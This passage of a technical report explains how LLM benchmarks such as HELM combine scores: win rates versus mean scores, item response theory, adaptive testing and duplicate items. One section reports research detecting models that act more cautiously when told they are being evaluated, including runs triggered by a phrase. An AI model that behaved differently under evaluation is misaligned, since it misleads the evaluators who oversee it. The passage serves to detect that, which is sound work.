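The procedure divides the ranking into tiers: first place, places 2 to 4, 5 to 9, 10 to 19, and 20 or lower. The evaluator first estimates the model's rank from a sample of 20 items. If the model falls in the lowest tier even after allowing for the error expected with so small a sample, the evaluation stops. Otherwise the evaluator moves on to samples of 50, 200 and 1,000 items, and finally to the full set, stopping as soon as the estimate is precise enough for the model's tier.

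The researchers tried this on seven models that HELM had added after the version they analysed. The estimated ranks were close to the full HELM ranks, and the computation fell by a factor of up to 200. The reduction is greatest for weak models, which need only a small sample. HELM's software later included the method.

Flash-HELM uses less compute to reproduce the full evaluation's ranking, including its faults. If a company moves up the full ranking by adding a weaker version of its own model, Flash-HELM is designed to give the same result.

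### Why HELM returned to averages

Stanford CRFM ranks models on HELM Capabilities by mean score, the average of dataset averages, rather than by win rate. It said it chose the mean score because win rate depends on which models are compared and can reverse their order over small differences in a scenario's scores. The later leaderboards for long documents and Arabic also use the mean score.

The change makes corrections simpler. In June 2026, Stanford CRFM reported that a bug had left out the supporting passages for some questions in two of the Arabic datasets. Fixing it changed some scores slightly. Correcting one model's result changes only that model's mean score, but it can also change other models' win rates.

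The long-document leaderboard shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Stanford CRFM published the scores of 11 models on five tasks, which are enough to calculate mean win rates as well. The table compares the two rules for the five models with the highest mean scores.

| Model | Mean score | Rank | Mean win rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
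| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. Maverick beats mini on three of the five tasks, but by only 0.001 on one and 0.007 on another. With only 100 items per task, such small differences are probably noise, yet each counts as a full win. This supports CRFM's second reason for the change.

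A different weakness of the mean score is that a task hardly affects the ranking if the models' scores on it are close together. The 11 models scored between 0.110 and 0.176 on summarising novels and between 0.56 and 0.88 on one of the question-answering tasks, although each task makes up a fifth of the mean. The narrow range of the summarisation scores may reflect the metric, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, more than any similarity in the quality of the summaries.

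An evaluator could rescale each task's scores to span the same range before averaging. But the rescaling would depend on the best and worst models in the comparison, so adding a model could again change the order of the others. A fixed scale avoids this problem. For HELM Capabilities, CRFM converted WildBench's ratings so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 1, regardless of the models' scores. This counts a one-point gain in conversation rating the same as an 11-percentage-point gain in mathematics accuracy, but the two gains may not be equally valuable.

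### One headline number or the full table

The main argument for a headline number is that anyone choosing a model has to combine the results somehow, and a published formula is easier to check than a private impression. A single number also makes it harder for developers to advertise only their best result. In the first release of HELM Lite, GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate, but models from Google, Meta, 01.AI and Writer each led at least one scenario, so all four companies could truthfully have claimed a first place.

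Averages can also be steadier than single results, as in Aali and colleagues' comparison of prompting methods. That helps a reader who wants the best model across all the datasets, but not one who needs a model for a single task.

The argument for publishing only the full table is that no set of weights suits everyone. A hospital and a software company use models differently, and a ranking that doesn't reflect those uses may mislead them. HELM began partly as a response to narrow evaluations. In its launch announcement, Bommasani and colleagues complained that developers had not tested considerations such as fairness and robustness in a unified way, and a single total hides those considerations again. Perlitz and colleagues advise keeping scores for distinct skills separate where possible, partly because combining them made the results less reliable.

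Withholding the headline number doesn't prevent aggregation, and the summaries readers make for themselves may be worse. A table of 37 models and 16 scenarios contains 592 numbers. Most readers will not study them all, and many will look at a familiar dataset or calculate their own average.

Some methods fall between the two. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers voting rules that let users rank systems according to their own preferences. Gordienko and colleagues suggest using pairwise majority if it gives a consistent ranking. If it doesn't, they suggest looking for a model that beats every other, and failing that, publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They applied this to 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. Forty gave a consistent ranking, 21 had a single model that beat all the rest, and 18 of the remaining 19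 gave a shortlist.

An evaluator can also leave some models unranked relative to each other. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a paper on algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, notes that benchmark designers usually aim for one complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem. A cautious alternative is to place one model above another only if it does at least as well on every dataset and better on at least one. In the invented example, this puts D above A and leaves every other pair undecided. This partial ranking is less informative than a full one, but it doesn't depend on how the datasets are weighted.

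To keep high capability from offsetting poor safety, an evaluator can set a minimum safety score and rank only the models that reach it. If a model has to pass at least one of the two safety items, A and D drop out, and B leads C on knowledge. The minimum is still a value judgment, but readers can see and dispute it more easily than one hidden in a weight of 0.75 that arose from the number of items.

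The best compromise is probably to publish the full table with a headline number and report how much each model's rank changes under other reasonable rules and weights. On the long-document leaderboard, GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and win rate. The next four models have such close mean scores that listing them as a group would be more accurate than ranking them second to fifth.

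## One ability scale fitted to the pooled answers

A model's average score depends on how hard its questions were. If one model has answered only HELM's older scenarios and another only the newer ones, their averages cannot show which is more capable. Item response theory (IRT) is meant to solve this by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together, on a single scale.

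### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, the simplest version of IRT, starts from the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 75% chance of answering correctly has odds of 3. The Rasch model assumes that the logarithm of these odds equals the model's ability $\theta_i$ minus the item's difficulty $b_j$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j$$

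Solving for $p_{ij}$, the chance that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly, gives

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher, because each unit, called a logit, multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds, so they equal about 1.1 logits.

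If two models answer the same item, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds of success is $e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$. Under the Rasch model, therefore, if one model has twice another's odds of success on one item, it has twice the odds on every item. In the invented example, A did better than C on knowledge but worse on safety. With only eight items this could be chance, but if the pattern continued over hundreds of items, one ability value per model could not describe their results.

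### Comparing models that answered different items

Suppose an evaluator has 100 easy items with a difficulty of −1 and 100 hard items with a difficulty of 1. Model G answers 70 of the easy items correctly, and model H answers 50 of the hard ones. Their estimated abilities are

$$\theta_G = -1 + \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = -0.15 \qquad \theta_H = 1 + \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} = 1.00$$

| Model | Observed result | Ability | Expected on easy items | Expected on hard items |
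|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 70% of easy items | −0.15 | 70% | 24% |
| H | 50% of hard items | 1.00 | 88% | 50% |

H has the lower score but the higher ability. Each ability has a standard error of about 0.2, so a gap of 1.15 is unlikely to be due to chance.

To compare G and H, the evaluator has to estimate the difficulties of the items from other models that answered both sets. Without such models, the evaluator could lower the difficulty of the hard items and the ability of H by two units each, and the results would fit equally well. H would then have an ability of −1 and rank below G. For the same reason, nobody can place HELM's frozen results on the same scale as a newer suite's unless some models or items appear in both.

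Even with such links, the comparison fails if the two sets test different things. If the easy items test knowledge and the hard ones test refusals, H's result on the hard items is a poor predictor of its result on the easy ones.

### Calibration, scoring and missing cells

Evaluators usually work in two stages. The first is **calibration**, in which they estimate the difficulties from a response matrix. They look for the values that make the recorded grades most probable, by maximising

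$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{observed}} \left[X_{ij}\ln p_{ij} + (1-X_{ij})\ln(1-p_{ij})\right]$$

A common method assumes that the models' abilities follow a bell curve and averages over that curve while estimating the difficulties.

The sum includes only cells that contain a grade, so a model doesn't have to answer every item. Skipping empty cells is reasonable when nobody ran the model on that dataset, but it can mislead when a cell is empty because of how the model responded. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analyzes results from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions. Some answers were missing because of safety filters and technical failures, so the paper leaves seven models with many gaps out of its main analysis.

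The second stage is **scoring**. The evaluators keep the difficulties fixed and find the ability that makes a new model's answers most probable. For the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number:

$$\sum_j p_{ij} = \sum_j X_{ij}$$

If every language model answers the same items, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their average score across all items. A Rasch scale can correct for models having answered different items, but datasets with more items still have more influence.

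### How much an item reveals about a model

An item that a model is almost certain to pass or fail reveals little about its ability. IRT measures this with **Fisher information**, which for the Rasch model is

$$I_j(\theta) = p_j(1-p_j)$$

An item provides the most information about a model's ability, 0.25, when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The information falls to 0.105 when ability and difficulty are two units apart and to 0.018 when they are four units apart. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items whose difficulty equals the model's ability give a standard error of 0.2. If the items are all four units too easy, the evaluator needs about 1,400 of them for the same precision.

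### More parameters for each item

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong from weak models equally sharply. The two-parameter model (2PL) lets items differ by multiplying $\theta_i-b_j$ by the item's discrimination $a_j$. The formula for combining HELM's MMLU grades with the Open LLM Leaderboard's probabilities works in much the same way. If a model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 88% when the discrimination is 2, but only 62% when it is 0.5. The item's information becomes $a_j^2p_j(1-p_j)$, so doubling the discrimination makes an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability four times as informative. Each correct answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination, so two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different abilities.

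The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a chance $g_j$ of guessing correctly:

$$p_{ij} = g_j + (1-g_j)\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

On a question with four options, $g_j$ might be 0.25. Under the Rasch model, a very weak language model would fail nearly every hard question, but it can get a quarter of them right by guessing.

IRT models with more parameters describe the items better but need more data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 language models. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. The Rasch model still did better on seven under a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily. The researchers chose the 2PL, partly because they wanted to pick out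 the most informative items.

The researchers also had to prevent extreme estimates. If an item divides the models perfectly into strong ones that pass and weak ones that fail, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. They therefore added assumptions that pull the estimates towards moderate values. To test the effect, they fitted the 2PL separately to two halves of the models and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On HarmBench, the added assumptions raised the share of discrimination that these items kept in the other half from 38% to 76%.

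### A Rasch scale for HELM

The largest application to HELM is by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. They took 22 datasets from five HELM collections: the original suite, HELM Lite, AIR-Bench, MMLU and a set of Thai examinations. They kept only answers that could be graded 1 or 0 and then removed

- duplicate questions
- questions on which every model received the same grade, since these can't separate models
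- questions that fewer than 30 models had answered
- models with fewer than 30 answers.

The published version covers 183 models and 78,712 questions. Truong and colleagues' March 2025 preprint covered 172 models and 217,268 questions, although they described their filters in the same words in both versions. Several datasets were about three times as large in the preprint. School mathematics, for example, had 3,000 questions instead of 997. HELM's original suite ran each question with three sets of worked examples, so the preprint may have counted each run as a separate question.

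The datasets differ greatly in size. Toxic comments make up 37% of the questions in the published version, MMLU 17% and AIR-Bench 6%. For the 67 models tested on toxicity detection, a single ability fitted to all the answers therefore depends heavily on that task.

Truong and colleagues hid 20% of the recorded grades, fitted the Rasch model to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones. They measured success with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

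The average AUC on the hidden grades was 0.83 with one ability per model for all datasets and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset. The researchers concluded that a single ability explains the models' performance well. The 2PL and 3PL did no better than the Rasch model, and the researchers think this is because they had too few language models to estimate the extra parameters.

### What the AUC figures can show

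AUC can be high even if models don't differ in ability. Suppose all models are equally able, half the items are easy and half are hard, and 90% of the models pass each easy item while 10% pass each hard one. Predicting each grade from the item's difficulty alone gives an AUC of 0.90, because most correct answers come from easy items and most wrong ones from hard items.

Truong and colleagues found something similar in HELM's data. They predicted each grade from the average result on that question, ignoring which model had answered it, and concluded that much of the predictive power came from difficulty rather than ability. An AUC of 0.83 is therefore good evidence that questions differ consistently in difficulty, but weaker evidence that one ability captures how models differ. The rise to 0.87 with separate abilities suggests that some models are better at certain datasets than their overall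 ability implies.

Another comparison seems to favor the Rasch model strongly. The researchers gave a language model 50 questions, scored it with both the Rasch model and a simple average, and used each score to predict its answers to 50 other questions. Predictions from the Rasch score had an average AUC of 0.78, while those from the simple average had 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers took this as evidence that the Rasch score generalizes to new questions and the simple average does not.

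But the result for the average follows from the design. A model that averages 60% on the first set gets a predicted chance of 60% on every question in the second set. All the predictions tie, so the AUC has to be 0.5 even if the model goes on to answer exactly 60% of the new questions correctly. (The researchers report a margin of 0.07 around this figure, which is puzzling because identical predictions should give exactly 0.5 every time.)

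The Rasch model's 0.78 does not test its ability estimates either. For any one language model, the predictions rank the questions from easiest to hardest regardless of its ability, so replacing every estimated ability with zero would leave each model's AUC unchanged. The experiment measures how much knowing the questions' difficulties improves the predictions. A fairer test would compare how accurately the two scores predict the total on the second set.

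A further experiment is better evidence for the method. For each dataset, the researchers drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each and used them to score a model left out of the calibration. In the three datasets they illustrate, the Rasch estimates from these subsets clustered around the ability estimated from the full dataset, while the averages split into a high group and a low group that both missed it. IRT is meant for cases like this, where scores come from different sets of questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that comparing averages is valid if all models answer the same questions.

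They also predicted ability from training compute, using the 77 models for which they had figures. The AUC was 0.82 for models and questions left out of the fitting, but as with the other AUC figures, question difficulty may account for much of this. They suggest that ability may reflect how closely a model matches the internet text it learned from, and that difficult questions may be those least like that text, but this remains a hypothesis.

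### Adaptive testing

Once the evaluator knows how difficult each question is, a new model doesn't have to answer all of them. In adaptive testing, the evaluator starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability and asks the question that would give the most information about it. After each answer, the evaluator updates the estimate and chooses the next question, stopping when the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

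In the Rasch model, the most informative question is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimated ability. One perfectly matched question gives as much information as five or six that are three units too easy. HELM's software can select questions this way, and its documentation page, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, links to question difficulties for 22 scenarios.

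Truong and colleagues report that adaptive testing needed 50% fewer questions on average than random selection, and up to 82% fewer, to reach a reliability of 95%. The preprint gave 53% and 86%. Reliability here is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimated abilities}}$$

The researchers measured the savings on 200 simulated test takers, not real language models, and drew their abilities from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If they also generated the answers from the fitted Rasch model, as is usual in such simulations, the result measures how much adaptive testing saves when that model is exactly right.

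The paper's finding that 31 adaptive questions were enough on AIR-Bench is hard to reconcile with this description. A Rasch question gives at most 0.25 units of information, so 31 questions give at most 7.75. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, reliability should then be no higher than about 0.89, and reaching 0.95 should take at least 76 questions. The simulated abilities may have been more spread out than described, which would make high reliability easier to reach.

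Adaptive testing also needs a large stock of questions. On AIR-Bench, a stock of only 50 questions was not enough to reach the target. Truong and colleagues developed two tools to make a larger stock affordable:

- One tool predicts a question's difficulty from its text, so that evaluators needn't run dozens of models on each new question. Its predictions gave results close to those of ordinary calibration.
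- The other is a language model that writes questions of a chosen difficulty. The difficulty of the new questions missed the target by only 0.15 on average, but this was the difficulty predicted by the first tool, not one measured from models' answers.

To check the generated questions against real answers, the researchers gave 35 models the original AIR-Bench questions and 2,000 generated ones. For the eight models left out of the calibration, ability estimates from the original questions had a correlation of 0.81 with estimates from the generated questions. This is encouraging, but eight models is a small sample. Some generated questions were faulty, including a reading puzzle whose text gave the answer to its question and then kept repeating it.

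### A misdated model and a reversed trend

Truong and colleagues suggest using ability estimates to track how a model changes between versions. As an example, they scored four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, where a higher ability means safer responses to risky requests. They date version 0125 to January 25, 2023, and conclude that safety improved from January to June 2023 and then fell in November.

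That date is a year too early. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (January 25, 2024) announced that this version would come out the following week, so it is the last of the four versions, not the first. The table gives the correct order and each version's chance of passing an item of difficulty 0.

| Version | Date | Ability | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March 2023 | 0.79 | 69% |
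| 0613 | June 2023 | 0.99 | 73% |
| 1106 | November 2023 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0125 | Announced January 2024 | −0.63 | 35% |

Measured safety rose slightly from March to June 2023 and then fell twice, the second time after November. OpenAI said that it would automatically move customers who used the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from version 0613 to version 0125, which by these estimates were the safest and least safe of the four versions. The scores don't show whether the later versions also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, which many users would count as an improvement.

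### Short safety tests on real models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested shorter evaluations using recorded answers from real models. They calibrated the items on 75% of the models, used the rest to check how well a few items could reproduce the full scores, and repeated this with 20 different splits.

They found that no single safety ability fitted the eight benchmarks well, so they built a fixed test of 25 items for each of three abilities. The table compares these tests with random sets of the same size. The error is the typical distance from the full score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the models matched their order in the full results.

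| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Harm in context | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing the items helped most with ranking models on truthfulness and hardly mattered for harm in context.

On three benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking. The researchers report a cost saving of 97% to 99%, but ten random items would save just as much, so the benefit of adaptive selection is the lower error. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

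For the average of all eight benchmarks, adaptive selection kept its advantage up to a larger number of items. Random selection needed about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones, and the two methods performed similarly beyond 100. These reductions are smaller than those in the HELM simulation, but they are better evidence of what an evaluator would gain in practice. They don't account for calibration, which requires many models to answer the full benchmarks first.

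### Detecting unusual answers

A fitted scale also gives the pattern of answers to expect from a model at each ability level. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones may have an ordinary total score but an unlikely pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether such patterns could expose a model that behaves more safely during an evaluation than in normal use.

Researchers told models in a prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every HarmBench item, some only for the kind of harm they handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of models behaving normally. It caught 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase and 90% of those with caution in one category, but only 35% of those with caution on every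 item, because a model that is always cautious looks much like a safer model.

Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Together, the two checks caught at least 94% of each kind of run. The comparison requires an honest earlier result, and a model trained to hide its behavior might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

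The researchers also compared models' individual answers over time, which can detect a change that a company has made without renaming the model. On a truthfulness benchmark, one model's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of the items, compared with about 2% expected from repeated sampling.

### Less precision for the strongest models

A benchmark can measure the best models much less precisely than typical ones. Sharma and colleagues fitted a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model to the answers of 29 language models on 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), after removing another 85 that every model failed. The questions' total information, which determines how precisely they measure ability, was highest at an ability of −0.35, close to the abilities of most of the models. It dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest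 models were. Small differences between these leading models may therefore be noise.

Engineering questions had the largest share of their information above an ability of 0 (69%), but there were only 18 of them. More questions at that level would help separate the leading models.

With only 29 models, the details are unreliable. Depending on the starting values, between 14% and 26% of the items had implausibly high discrimination, which Sharma and colleagues capped at 5. The information peak also shifted. The general patterns, including which models ranked highest, were stable.

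The study also tested whether one ability was enough to explain the results across HLE's eight subject areas. It compared the real results with those of simulated models that had only one ability, which is a stricter test than a high AUC. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the main variation between items, close to the 3.1% that arose by chance in the simulations. But the models' rankings varied more from subject to subject than one ability would predict, with a median correlation between subjects of 0.43, compared with 0.68 in the simulations. One ability accounts for most of the pattern on HLE, but a model's overall rank can still be a misleading guide to its rank in a particular subject.

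### A scale fitted to benchmark averages

For many benchmarks, only the average scores are public. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the 2PL to use these instead of individual answers:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They required each model to have results on at least four benchmarks to ensure enough overlap between benchmarks.

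A single ability scale makes it possible to compare models released years apart that have no benchmark in common. The scale also depends on how designers divide their benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, each half contributes its own score, so the original benchmark effectively counts twice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend collecting item-level results.

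Fitting the scale to individual answers avoids this problem, because splitting a dataset doesn't change its items. But then each dataset counts roughly in proportion to its size. In the HELM pool, the toxic comments would have 74 times as many items as the test of filling in missing data.

Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes a 90% interval for each of the other models. The benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

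To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where differences in capability visibly affect the score. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* includes a toy calculation of how precision falls outside this range. The margin of error on estimated capability was 0.75 points for one hypothetical result, but 4 points for a score of 95%, because the benchmark was then nearly saturated. Difficulty is also uncertain for new benchmarks on which most models still score near zero, and Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these are probably too high.

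For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single scale explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. But it underestimated some Claude models on software engineering and overestimated several on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Adding people to the scale causes a larger problem, because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another forum post, therefore gives each test taker four abilities instead of one.

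## Duplicate and overlapping items

The Rasch model estimates a model's ability by adding up the evidence from every item. In the invented example, it would count A's success on K4 as new evidence, although K4 is a word-for-word copy of K3. A simple average also counts both. Large pools of test questions contain many exact copies, as well as items that overlap in less obvious ways.

### How items come to overlap

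Exact copies often come from exams that reuse questions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) drew on past exams from an education ministry that had said it would reuse questions. In many years, more than 30% of the questions also appeared in another year's exam.

Copies can survive in a finished dataset too. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) audited TMMLU+, a Traditional Chinese dataset modelled on MMLU. Of its 23,072 questions, 1,720 were identical to at least one other, forming 821 groups. Keeping one question from each group would remove 899 questions, or 3.9% of the dataset. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) examined 420 questions written by several language models. Eleven questions each appeared word for word in the output of two to six models, and another 36 groups of questions posed the same task in different words.

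The same dataset can also appear in more than one collection. Liang and colleagues took seven of HELM Lite's ten scenarios from the original suite, including the same five MMLU subjects. Mai and Liang's full MMLU leaderboard also includes those subjects. An analyst who pools all three collections could count the same econometrics question three times, or five times if each of the original suite's three runs is counted separately.

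Truong and colleagues may have counted some questions more than once in the preprint of their Rasch study of HELM. They removed duplicates, but their list still has 32,117 MMLU questions, while MMLU itself has about 14,000. The list also has 2,000 medical licensing questions. The original suite's repeated runs don't explain that figure, because HELM Lite introduced those questions to HELM and used one run and at most 1,000 items per scenario. The preprint doesn't say how the researchers identified duplicates.

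New datasets often borrow from old ones. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that its law, history, health and philosophy questions all come from MMLU. Borrowing can spread mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the answer key. They found errors that later benchmarks had inherited from older datasets, sometimes in many generated variants, so a model that answers such a question correctly loses a point on every copy.

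Some overlap is deliberate. For *AIR-Bench 2024*, GPT-4 rewrote base prompts in unusual dialects or with appeals to authority. If every base prompt has both versions, the roughly 5,700 prompts come from only about 1,900 originals. The rewrites were meant to keep the original meaning but did not always do so. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that uses "bird" as slang for a woman working in technology. Some models wrote about actual birds and so answered a different request.

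Reading tests such as DROP include several different questions about the same passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong.

Identical grades are not enough to show that items overlap. If each item's grades form a column of ones and zeros, one for each model, then three models allow only eight different columns, so any table with nine items has at least two identical columns. Very easy items can have identical columns even in larger tables. If exactly one of 60 models fails each of 1,000 items, those items can produce only 60 different columns. Deleting every repeated column would discard real evidence.

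### What copies do to a score

The next table shows the effect of removing K4 from the invented example under the three pooling rules.

| Model | Item average, with K4 | Without K4 | Average of dataset averages, with K4 | Without K4 | Mean win rate, with K4 | Without K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.571 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
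| C | 0.375 | 0.429 | 0.583 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B moves from a tie for first place to a clear lead on the item average. The three-way tie in mean win rate also disappears, because A no longer beats B on knowledge, where both pass three of the five remaining items. The average of dataset averages changes less because it gives each dataset a fixed weight, so a copy can shift weight only among the items of its own dataset.

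In a large pool, the effect is usually smaller. Let $d$ be the share of items that are redundant copies, $s_c$ a model's average on those copies, and $s'$ its average after their removal. The copies change its score by

$$s-s' = d\,(s_c-s')$$

Copies make up 3.9% of TMMLU+. If a model scores 20 points higher on the copies than on the cleaned dataset, its overall score is about 0.8 points too high. An error of that size could matter in a close comparison, such as Gemini's half-point lead on HELM Capabilities, unless the other model's score is inflated by as much.

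Duplicates do more harm when they are concentrated in one subject. In the questions that *Agents-as-Peers* examined, redundancy was 38% for reasoning and logic but only 2% for creative tasks, so reasoning received more weight than intended.

Adaptive testing can worsen the effect of duplicates. A copy has the same difficulty as its original, so if the original was the most informative question for a model, the test is likely to choose the copy soon after. Several of the questions in a short test could then be copies of one another.

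### False precision

Copies also make a score look more certain than it is. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 Rasch items, the standard error of its estimated ability is 0.20. Counting each item twice lowers the reported error to 0.14, although the model has answered nothing new. Suppose two models measured this way differ in estimated ability by 0.45. With 100 items, the usual 95% margin for chance is about 0.55, so the gap falls within it. With the doubled items, the margin shrinks to about 0.39 and the same gap appears significant.

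The calculation goes wrong because it assumes **local independence**. For a model of known ability, the probability of a whole set of grades should equal the product of the probabilities for each item:

$$P(X_{i1},\ldots,X_{iN}\mid\theta_i)=\prod_{j=1}^{N}P(X_{ij}\mid\theta_i)$$

Local independence means that once we know the model's ability and the items' difficulties, its grade on one item does not help us predict its grade on another. If a model has an even chance of passing each of two copies, K3 and K4, local independence implies that it passes both 25% of the time. But if it always gives both copies the same answer, it passes both 50% of the time.

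The **design effect** measures how much related items increase the variance of an average. For groups of $m$ items whose grades have a correlation of $r$ within each group, it is

$$1+(m-1)r$$

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. If items come in pairs that always receive the same grade, $m=2$ and $r=1$, so the design effect is 2 and 200 items count as 100. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 500 questions count as about 278.

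At a higher temperature, a model may pass one copy and fail the other, so the second copy works like a second attempt at the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, while using twice as many different questions would halve it. More repeats can't reduce the variance by more than two-thirds in this example, because the score still depends on which questions the designers chose.

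Miller also measured the effect with real models on three datasets. RACE-H is a reading test, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The table compares the ordinary standard error, which treats all questions as independent, with one that accounts for groups of related questions. Both are in points on a scale of 100.

| Dataset | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Error allowing for groups | Equivalent independent questions |
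|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

The last column is derived from the ratio of the two errors, whose square is the design effect. Sharing a passage matters a lot on DROP but little on RACE-H, so evaluators need to measure the correlation rather than guess it from the format. For MGSM, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem.

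An IRT model accounts for part of this correlation, because it assigns a high difficulty to all ten translations of a problem that is hard in every language. Local independence fails only if the grades are still related after allowing for ability and difficulty, for example because one model happens to have learned the trick that a problem requires.

### Finding related items

The simplest way to find exact copies is text hashing, in which a program converts each item into a short code and looks for repeated codes. Small differences in spacing or punctuation change the code, so the program first standardises the text. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* compared standardised texts and also sorted the answer options so that reordered copies would match.

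Questions with identical text can be mistaken for duplicates if their context is missing. One econometrics question in MMLU refers to the situation in "question 21" without including that question, and another question with the same wording could concern a different situation. TMMLU+ has two copies of a chemistry question with different answers, 5 and 7, so someone has to check such matches by hand.

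Generic wording makes duplicate searches flag more questions that aren't duplicates. *mR3* (2025) compared the options as well as the questions because many questions consisted of little more than "which of the following is correct". But comparing options can miss copies whose options have changed, as in MMLU-Pro, which usually offers ten options instead of MMLU's four. *SurgiQ* (2026) searched for five-word sequences shared by its surgery questions and about 207,000 others, and flagged 25 pairs. Most shared only a stock exam phrase, and reviewers removed 12 questions.

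Embedding similarity can find paraphrases and translations. An embedding model converts each item into a vector (a list of numbers), and a program measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Two questions about the same topic can score almost as high as two versions of one question. In *Physics-R1* (2026), a language model checked pairs of physics problems that an embedding model had matched. All 17 pairs scoring at least 0.95 were close duplicates, but only 10 of the 127 between 0.90 and 0.95 were.

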